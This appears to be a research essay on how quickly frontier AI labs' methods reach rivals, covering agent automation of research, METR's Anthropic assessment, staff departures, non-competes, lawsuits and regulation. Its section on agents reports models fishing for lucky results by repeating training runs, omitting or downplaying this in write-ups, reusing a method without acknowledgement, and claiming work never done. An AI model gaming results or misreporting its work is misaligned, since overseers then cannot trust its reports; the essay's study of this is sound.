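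| Knowledge keeps spreading | It stays at a matter of months, even after big innovations. | Rivals know that a major advance exists but still cannot reproduce it a year or two later. |
| Compute and money decide | It depends on each rival's compute. Rich rivals keep up and poorer ones fall behind. | A rival with as much compute as the leader falls steadily further behind because it lacks the leader's methods. |
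| AI does not yet do the research that matters | It stays about as long as it is now until agents begin to choose research directions. | A lab's agents, with little human direction, find an important method that people at every lab had missed. |
| Theft keeps followers close | It shrinks after each theft and then grows until the next one. | A rival steals a frontier model along with the methods behind it and gets no closer to the leader. |

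## How much research work AI systems have taken over from people

Staff who know a lab's methods can take them to a rival when they leave, no matter how much of the code agents write. So the number of hours agents work matters less than who decides what they work on and who understands their results.

### What agents do at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

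Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and one in ten more than $7,000 worth. These figures don't show how much the agents achieved, because hours spent on dead ends count towards the total.

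OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs have also grown. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output in August. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

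The planning figure is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Coding a project takes thousands of lines, compared with a sentence to recommend dropping it, so planning would be a small share of the output even if researchers often took an agent's advice.

The record of interventions is better evidence that people still follow the work. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. To correct an agent partway through, a person usually has to understand the task well enough to see what is going wrong. However, a brief nudge may count the same in these figures as an hour of explanation.

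OpenAI published a follow-up in November. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that its agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. Their success varied a lot with the type of work, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, yet OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

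Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to complete, so agents would probably finish less than 46% of all two-to-four-hour tasks in the lab. At that success rate, somebody has to know the work well enough to tell which attempts succeeded.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside study of whether agents speed up a lab's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of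 the evidence they found most informative.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

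Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understates how capable Anthropic's older models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

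The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it hard to deny a lasting change of pace, but outsiders would have had trouble detecting it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that there was a single jump, with the model Mythos, and no lasting change.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

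Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but labs also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

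Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the lab doubles its experiment compute to match, progress doubles. With the extra labour alone, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast. In this model, 55% of the combined effect comes from AI and 45% from compute, so METR's 80% becomes 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

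This assumes the lab can keep adding compute at a constant price. If extra chips have to come from training runs or paying customers, the lab will add fewer, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. But Tadepalli calculates that for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about two and a half times with each doubling.

The dispute matters a lot to a follower with few chips, which could not copy Anthropic's speed-up just by using similar agents. It matters less for leaks, because on either account each researcher now runs many more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. A researcher who tests ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one probably knows less about why the unsuccessful ones failed.

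Each researcher's output may have risen much more than the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the lab needs four to nine times as much labour, which is the square of the algorithmic speed-up. The lab also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

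Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. The tenfold estimate doesn't establish whether more knowledge would leak out when researchers leave. If they gained ten days' experience each day, someone who left after a year would take ten years' worth with them. If they instead got ten days' work a day out of agents and read only the summaries, they might leave knowing little more than before.

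Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and they are unlikely to know it as well as code they typed themselves. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

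### Whether agents can find a method on their own

AI agents can keep a discovery from everyone only if they get from a goal to a working method without any person learning the method. InnovationEval, the test that Owen and Bye described in October 2026, measures whether agents can do this.

Owen and Bye picked a recently published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then gave the same problem to two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. They compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

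On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. But its technique slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15% of the gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A lab that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, and those people would learn the results.

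Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training could not match its score either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the score even when given the text of the paper. A follower's agents might similarly struggle with a method that a former employee of the leader had described to them. For now, a follower probably benefits from hiring someone who has made the method work.

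The test covers only one method, and its budget of 3,000 chip-hours was tiny by a lab's standards, since a cluster of 32,000 chips would use that up in under six minutes. A lab could run thousands of agents with far more compute and let them build on one another's work. It could also have a person supply the idea and guide the agents as they try it out.

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments and interprets the results while a separate coding agent does the programming. The eight tasks represent frontier AI research, and 24 human experts also tried them. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts' score with less than half the experimental compute, although the margin is uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

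An agent can choose good experiments and still report them unreliably. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions that scientists at American national laboratories had suggested. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. An integrity check rejected 114 of them, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. Most of the papers were in the physical sciences, so the failure rate may not apply to AI research, but the false claims resemble those in InnovationEval.

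Agents may therefore already be better than experts at planning experiments within a problem that a person has set. They cannot yet reliably find a new method and report honestly on whether it works. As long as people have to check the agents' work, they will know the important findings, even if they forget most of the experiments that led to them.

### How many people know the method

Labs could also limit leaks by employing fewer researchers, but they seem to be adding agents to their staff rather than replacing people. The Anthropic employee who said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up was describing a growing workforce, and Cotra assumes the number of human researchers is rising at roughly its old rate. An employee's impression and a modelling assumption are weak evidence about headcount, though they fit the large sums labs have offered to recruit researchers. OpenAI's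 ratio of agent work to human work would rise if people left, but its researchers' growing use of agents is enough to explain a large increase.

Researchers at OpenAI appear to ask colleagues for help less often, even as the staff grows. Several teams used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that were going wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they ask them instead. OpenAI reports that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure.

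Some know-how that used to pass between colleagues now seems to pass through agents. When researchers took problems to office hours, at least two people usually learned the answer, and a specialist who heard the same complaint from twenty researchers could work out what was wrong with the system. If an agent fixes the problem in a minute, perhaps nobody learns what caused it.

Rivals have probably lost little from this so far, because knowing how to fix OpenAI's internal systems is of limited use at a company with different ones. They would lose more if researchers began asking agents, instead of one another, why a training method works and when it fails. That could happen soon. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its model Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

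The most direct test would be to count the people who could rebuild a lab's training method from memory. The lab could list the ten changes that most improved its latest model, then ask its researchers to explain, without access to the code or an agent, what each change does, how to make it work and which earlier versions failed. If dozens of people could explain every change, a rival could still learn nearly all of them by hiring. If nobody could explain three of them, a rival couldn't learn those three by hiring, and the lab would learn that it no longer understood its own model.

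Labs are more likely to publish simpler measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how labs divide their compute. The share alone would be a poor guide to leaks, because agents could do nine-tenths of the work in a lab whose staff still read every important result. It would help more if labs also reported how many of the changes they adopted began as an agent's idea, and how many employees studied each change before it went into a training run.

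## What departing staff carry to rivals

A researcher who changes labs and obeys their old contract takes memory and skill but no files. They know which ideas worked, which failed and how, and what the old lab planned to try next. They also have the tacit knowledge needed to make a method work, such as which of forty settings matters. Gilson (1999) argues in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* that this kind of knowledge moves between companies most effectively when the person who has it changes jobs.

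### Why failures are worth knowing

Suppose a lab has twenty plausible fixes for a problem, only one of them works, and each takes a week to test. If the lab tries them in random order, it will need 10.5 weeks on average. A new colleague who knows the answer cuts this to one week. A colleague who knows only that fifteen of the fixes fail cuts it to three weeks, saving about four-fifths as much time.

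Knowing which ideas failed at a lab can mislead a rival, because an idea may have failed through a bug. A former employee who remembers why it failed can often tell whether the cause was a bug or the idea itself, which makes them more useful than a list of failed ideas.

Knowledge of what failed is also very hard to police. When someone at the new lab proposes one of the fifteen dead ends, the newcomer may only look doubtful and suggest starting elsewhere, without handing over any document. If the old employer sued, its evidence would be that the rival had not run a particular experiment.

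Most American states have adopted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, provided its owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A record of failed experiments could qualify. But employees may take their general skills and knowledge of the industry to a new job, and Gilson calls the line between these and the employer's secrets "blurred at very best". Lawsuits over where that line falls are slow and expensive, and a company that sues in California must identify the secret it wants to protect, which risks spreading it further.

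Gilson makes an exception for clear cases, such as when a former employee has copied documents. The exception matters for automated research because much of a lab's knowledge is stored in files.

### How fast industrial secrets spread

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their work. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year after it existed. AI labs that match one another within months are therefore leaking information only somewhat faster than ordinary industry did forty years ago. Mansfield's figures cover every route by which information gets out and don't separate out what departing staff carried.

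A firm may also have information before it can use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the spread of knowledge by the most common delay between a piece of work and later work that cites it. Between firms, the delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's one year partly because it takes time to write papers and obtain patents. The rest of the difference is probably the time a firm needs to develop what it has heard into something of its own, which experienced recruits can shorten.

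Almeida and Kogut (1999) tested the role of staff more directly, in the semiconductor industry. They traced the later patents that cited important inventions and followed the inventors from employer to employer. Citations clustered near the original invention only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and engineers' moves between firms influenced how knowledge spread locally. Citations are imperfect evidence because they show that two inventions are related but not who told whom. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless engineers took knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

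### Agreements not to compete

Employers can try to keep departing staff from taking what they know to rivals with a non-compete agreement, an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since the nineteenth century. Gilson traces the rule to the new state's hurried effort to assemble a legal code. He argues that it helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and engineers there changed employers less often.

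Individual companies would not have chosen this arrangement, because each would like to hire freely from its neighbours while keeping its own people. In Silicon Valley's early years, employers did sue those who left. Gilson recounts a late example from 1997, when eleven programmers left the database company Informix for Oracle. Informix sued all of them, and Oracle paid for billboards advising Informix to hire programmers instead of lawyers.

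Gilson's history compares only two regions, and they differed in much more than contract law. The personal computer ruined the main business of many Boston companies, and California employers had other ways to keep people, such as granting shares that employees forfeit if they leave early.

Michigan provides a cleaner test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, then repealed the ban in 1985 while reforming its antitrust law, apparently by accident. "We were not even thinking about noncompete language," a Michigan lawyer later recalled. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. An inventor whose next patent belonged to a different company had presumably changed jobs.

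After the repeal, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers than inventors in the other states, according to the working paper version of the 2009 article. The drop was larger for inventors who built mainly on their own company's patents and for those who specialised in a narrow field. A programmer with common skills can find work at a company that doesn't compete with their last employer, but a specialist often can't. AI researchers who know how to train frontier models are specialists, and almost everyone who wants to hire them competes with their employer.

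The result is less secure than it looks. Job moves rose in Michigan too, from 7.2% to 9.0% of the patents in the data, but less than in the other states, where they rose from 8.0% to 10.8%. The repeal also left agreements signed before 1985 unenforceable, so its effect should have grown slowly as people signed new contracts. Instead, the measured effect was strong for several years and then faded. Non-competes probably make specialists less likely to change employers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

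OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where they cannot use non-competes. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that it was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, some of them on full pay. The faster research moves, the less a recruit's knowledge is worth after such a wait.

### The hiring contests of 2025 and 2026

Most American labs have to rely on pay, loyalty and the courts instead, but pay has not secured much loyalty. Meta spent heavily in 2025 to recruit researchers for its new superintelligence group. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) reports that several of the most prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta had also hired away the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

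Thinking Machines, the startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic the same summer.

Axios describes the frontier labs as one tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool. Staff who move between labs carry knowledge in every direction. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a startup and later returns brings back the startup's ideas, and a leading lab can learn from its followers by hiring their staff. Hiring therefore narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than the leader does.

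Automation may already be increasing staff turnover at labs. According to Axios, some researchers believe they have limited time to earn a premium for their expertise, because AI systems will eventually do more of the work. That gives them a reason to take better-paid jobs now, while they still have bargaining power. Automation could therefore increase the knowledge a lab loses to rivals before eventually reducing it.

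### What the courts have done

The main lawsuits between AI companies fit Gilson's distinction between copied files and knowledge in people's heads. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had planned to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, quit three days later, and then admitted in writing to stealing secrets and trying to cover it up. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded days after the filing that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. By then Li also faced a criminal investigation.

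xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself, which it sued that September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, and on June 15 she dismissed the case for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

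OpenAI asked Li about his past work while recruiting him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's view that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. An interviewer can learn a good deal from the answer. heise's *AI secrets* adds that even if OpenAI had known that Li was offering stolen secrets, knowledge alone would not have broken the law. xAI would have had to allege that OpenAI acquired, used or disclosed them. When the case ended in June, xAI could still appeal, and its suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still open.

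Apple's suit against OpenAI has got further, though it concerns consumer hardware, not model training. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026. In August it said that at least eleven more had kept or used its confidential information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI responded in October by alleging that a former employee had given Apple files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that by the end of that month the judge had ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment practices. The case was by then moving towards trial.

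More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Even if all of Apple's allegations about thirteen of them are true, Apple hasn't accused hundreds of others of anything, and they took their experience with them too. The lawsuits may make people more careful about laptops and interview slides, but they do little to stop people from using what they remember.

### Whether automation leaves less to carry

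A lab run mostly by agents should have fewer leaks because it needs fewer researchers, so fewer can leave. Automation also makes it easier to divide the work so that no employee sees all of it. Human teams work much less well when they can't talk to one another, because someone on one project often knows what is wrong with another. Agents could read every project's records and combine the results, while each employee saw only one part.

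Researchers who can ask an agent why an old experiment failed do not need to remember the answer, and they lose access to the agent when they leave. To take that knowledge with them, they would have to copy records, which security staff can detect and courts can punish. Automation would thus move knowledge out of people's memories, where the law protects it least, and into files, where the law protects it most. Knowledge of failed experiments would move first, because agents already run many experiments that nobody studies closely.

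Even when departing staff copy files, a lab might struggle to prove that a rival used them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses this difficulty. In one case it describes, the former chief executive of a self-driving car company allegedly copied its source code and founded a competitor. A rule about which training data to discard is harder to detect than copied source code, because it isn't recognizable in the finished model.

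However, the people who remain would probably each know more. Someone who directs agents on ten projects has to understand something about all ten, and can compare them. The number of people who could take important knowledge to a rival may also already be smaller than labs' headcounts suggest. Tom Davidson told Transformer that only "double digits" of top researchers might be driving the biggest innovations. If so, a lab that cut its research staff from a thousand to a hundred could keep nearly all of these people, and each would know about more of its work than before.

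### A thousand researchers or a hundred

The net effect depends on how much more each remaining person knows. Two hypothetical labs use the same training method, which has a hundred parts of equal value. One lab employs 1,000 researchers who each know 2% of the method. The other has automated most of its work and employs 100 researchers who each know 20%. In both labs, 5% of the researchers join a rival each year, independently of one another, and knowledge is spread evenly.

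About fifty people leave the large lab each year and about five leave the small one, but on average both labs leak the same share of their method. In either lab, 20 people know each part of the method, which is 2% of the large lab's 1,000 staff and 20% of the small lab's 100. A part stays secret for the year only if all 20 stay. Each person has a 95% chance of staying, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. On average, then, 64% of each lab's method leaks in a year.

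| Lab | People who know each part | Yearly departure rate | Share of the method that leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, each knowing 2% | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 researchers, each knowing 20% | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 researchers, each knowing 2% | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 researchers, each knowing 20%, after rivals raise their offers | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 researchers, each knowing 20%, after the lab raises their pay | 20 | 2% | 33% |

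Cutting staff helps a lab keep its secrets only if each remaining person's knowledge grows by a smaller factor than the headcount shrinks. In the third row, each person's knowledge does not grow, and the leak falls to a tenth of the method. The argument for closed channels assumes a lab like this, where agents hold most of the knowledge and people see only fragments.

The share of staff who leave also varies more from year to year at the small lab. In about one year in eight, two or fewer of its hundred researchers leave, and rivals learn at most 40% of the method. Years when eight or more leave are about as common. The large lab loses close to fifty people every year.

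The two labs differ most when a rival chooses whom to hire. To learn about 59% of the method, it would need to hire 44 people from the large lab but only 4 from the small one. If it would pay $2 million to each of the 44, it could offer $22 million to each of the 4 for the same total. Each of the 4 would also know how a fifth of the method fits together, whereas the 44 would bring small pieces that someone would have to assemble.

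This makes the assumption of equal departure rates doubtful. Rivals would bid more for each person in the small lab, and the lab would pay more to keep them. It is not obvious who would win. A leader that earns large profits from being ahead can afford to outbid a follower that would only share the market. But Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to compute, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, and money can't always make up for these. The table's last two rows show that the departure rate matters a great deal in a lab where a few people each know so much.

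The example also leaves out how the large lab would become the small one. If it dismissed 900 of its 1,000 researchers, about 18 of the 20 people who knew each part of the method would lose their jobs. If a third of those dismissed joined rivals, the chance that none of the 18 took that part to a rival would be less than one in a thousand, so nearly the whole method would get out at once.

What departing researchers know about a lab's methods would soon be out of date if AI agents kept improving those methods quickly. A lab could also delay a wave of departures to rivals by keeping researchers on the payroll after it no longer needed their work, roughly as DeepMind's paid non-competes do for a year at a time. No frontier lab is known to have dismissed most of its researchers because agents could do their work.

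### Data that would settle it

Researchers have already built the sort of dataset that could test these claims, though for a different purpose. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study that linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The data show who moved, when and for how much, but not what they took with them. The usual evidence of that is becoming harder to find. After moving permanently from a university to a company, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year. They filed far more patents, but patent applications generally stay unpublished for 18 months, a long time in this industry.

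A better test would start by counting the employees who can explain each major change to a lab's latest model. The lab would also record whether a person or an agent found the change, which of those employees left, and where they went. Rivals would report when they began using the same method and whether they had hired anyone who understood it. No lab will show this information to a competitor, so an outsider would need access to several labs at once, on terms like those METR had at Anthropic.

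A study could compare rivals that hired someone who knew a method with rivals that did not. If both groups adopted the method equally soon, departing staff were never the main channel through which methods reach rivals, and automating their work will not close that channel. If the hirers were faster to adopt methods found by people but not those found by agents, automation is closing off departing staff as a channel. If they were faster with both, the people who direct the agents still understand enough of the work to take it with them.

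## What rivals learn from papers and safety disclosures

A rival can learn a published method without hiring anyone. Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, with seven other researchers. The paper gave the equations, layer sizes, training schedule and hardware. The largest model trained on eight chips for three and a half days. Google also released the code, and a year later OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model.

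### What labs had stopped publishing before agents arrived

OpenAI had become less open by March 2023, when its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report did say that OpenAI had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Rivals could learn from this that such predictions work, but not how to make them. Even that much is useful to know before committing a large budget to one training run.

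Google DeepMind published freely for longer, but then began holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that a DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Some followers, including DeepSeek, still publish detailed accounts of their methods.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition had new questions and new companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in 2025.

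Automation can reduce what rivals learn from the leading labs' papers only a little further. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published a full recipe for any flagship model since GPT-4 came out, yet Chinese labs have stayed fairly close to them. Either the leaders' papers were not what kept followers close, or other channels made up for the loss. The second possibility is worse for followers, because hiring is one of those channels and automation may weaken it.

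### Credit, careers and cheap papers

Labs publish partly because their researchers want credit, so a lab that relies on agents has one less reason to publish. But it still has to attract the few people who direct the agents, and good papers help it recruit. It may also want to influence governments by publishing warnings, which competitors can read too. For example, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used previously unreported internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development and that most institutions might not be ready for what follows.

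Agents also make papers easier to write, since they keep records of every experiment and can turn them into a draft overnight. This should mostly produce more of the papers that labs were already willing to release, because the effort of writing was never what kept GPT-4's training method secret. Rivals would then have more to read. They would also have more to check before relying on any of it, as long as agents misreport their own results as often as they did in recent tests.

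Labs have more reason to keep publishing safety research than any other kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers at AI companies study one another's papers, risk reports and system cards (the documents that labs publish about a model's abilities and dangers) to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring agents. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share such details in private, so they learn mainly from what is public. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that these documents rarely give enough detail to be as helpful as they could be.

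A detailed safety paper could also help a rival automate more of its research. If a lab found a reliable way to catch agents fishing for lucky results, as those in Owen and Bye's test did, the method would be worth sharing for safety. It would also remove one of the main reasons people must check agents' research, both at that lab and at any rival that copied the method.

### What Anthropic cut from METR's assessment

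METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests largely on evidence the public cannot see. The company data METR reviewed included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Anthropic let METR publish METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under their agreement, METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not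 discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

Mowshowitz points out that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check one of the more alarming conclusions, that METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration from continuing. In a passage that Brinsa quotes, METR acknowledged that the cuts left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An outside statistician with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

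Outsiders can't tell how much the redacted pages would have helped a competitor, but the kinds of evidence involved make Anthropic's claim believable. Suppose a leader had moved half its compute into reinforcement learning and its models were still improving steadily. A follower that learned this could make the same change without first running the experiments that justified it. It could also use a list of the leader's bottlenecks to decide which problems to start on early. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar defence on X, while accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

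Rivals can learn something even from the published conclusion. A lab that doubted whether agents were worth their cost now has an outside estimate that agents account for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. That gives the lab a reason to spend more on trying to do the same, even though it doesn't know how Anthropic did it.

Some of what Anthropic kept private would not have been useful to a competitor. Its public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Knowing that the figure might be above two could hardly have helped a rival train a better model. The public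 had more use for this information, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Anthropic has treated other subjects differently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines how the company assessed the danger of its models acting against people's wishes. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or vetoed it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had seen only the internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to give away. Still, the contrast is consistent with Anthropic guarding knowledge about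 how to speed up research rather than bad news in general.

### What the law asks about internal models

Most rules for AI developers focus on released products, which outsiders can examine. A model that a lab uses only internally produces no customer complaints, press reviews or independent tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four sets of rules treated such models as of January 2026.

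| Rules | What they ask about internal models | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and no independent body verifies the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Developers must register, but their internal systems need not appear on the register |
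| EU AI Act and code of practice | A high-level safety framework, with a detailed report on each model once the lab puts it on the market | Labs decide for themselves which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |
| Proposed US federal act (AIREA) | Code, data and weights, if regulators request them | Enforcement applies only to systems released outside the company |

Some of these weaknesses concern which systems the rules cover. The EU act can apply to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. A lab that kept its automated researcher for its own experiments would have a better argument for this exemption than one that sold it, so the rule could favour the secretive lab.

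California's and New York's laws also might not cover a capable automated researcher, because its training compute could fall below their threshold, as it did for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Kwon and Casper also argue that a quarterly summary describes an internal model at one moment, while a lab can retrain the model or connect it to new tools every week because no customers need a stable version. They add that regulators cannot tell which internal systems exist unless the lab tells them. Under the federal proposal, regulators could demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that there was a model worth asking about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with direct access to monitoring data.

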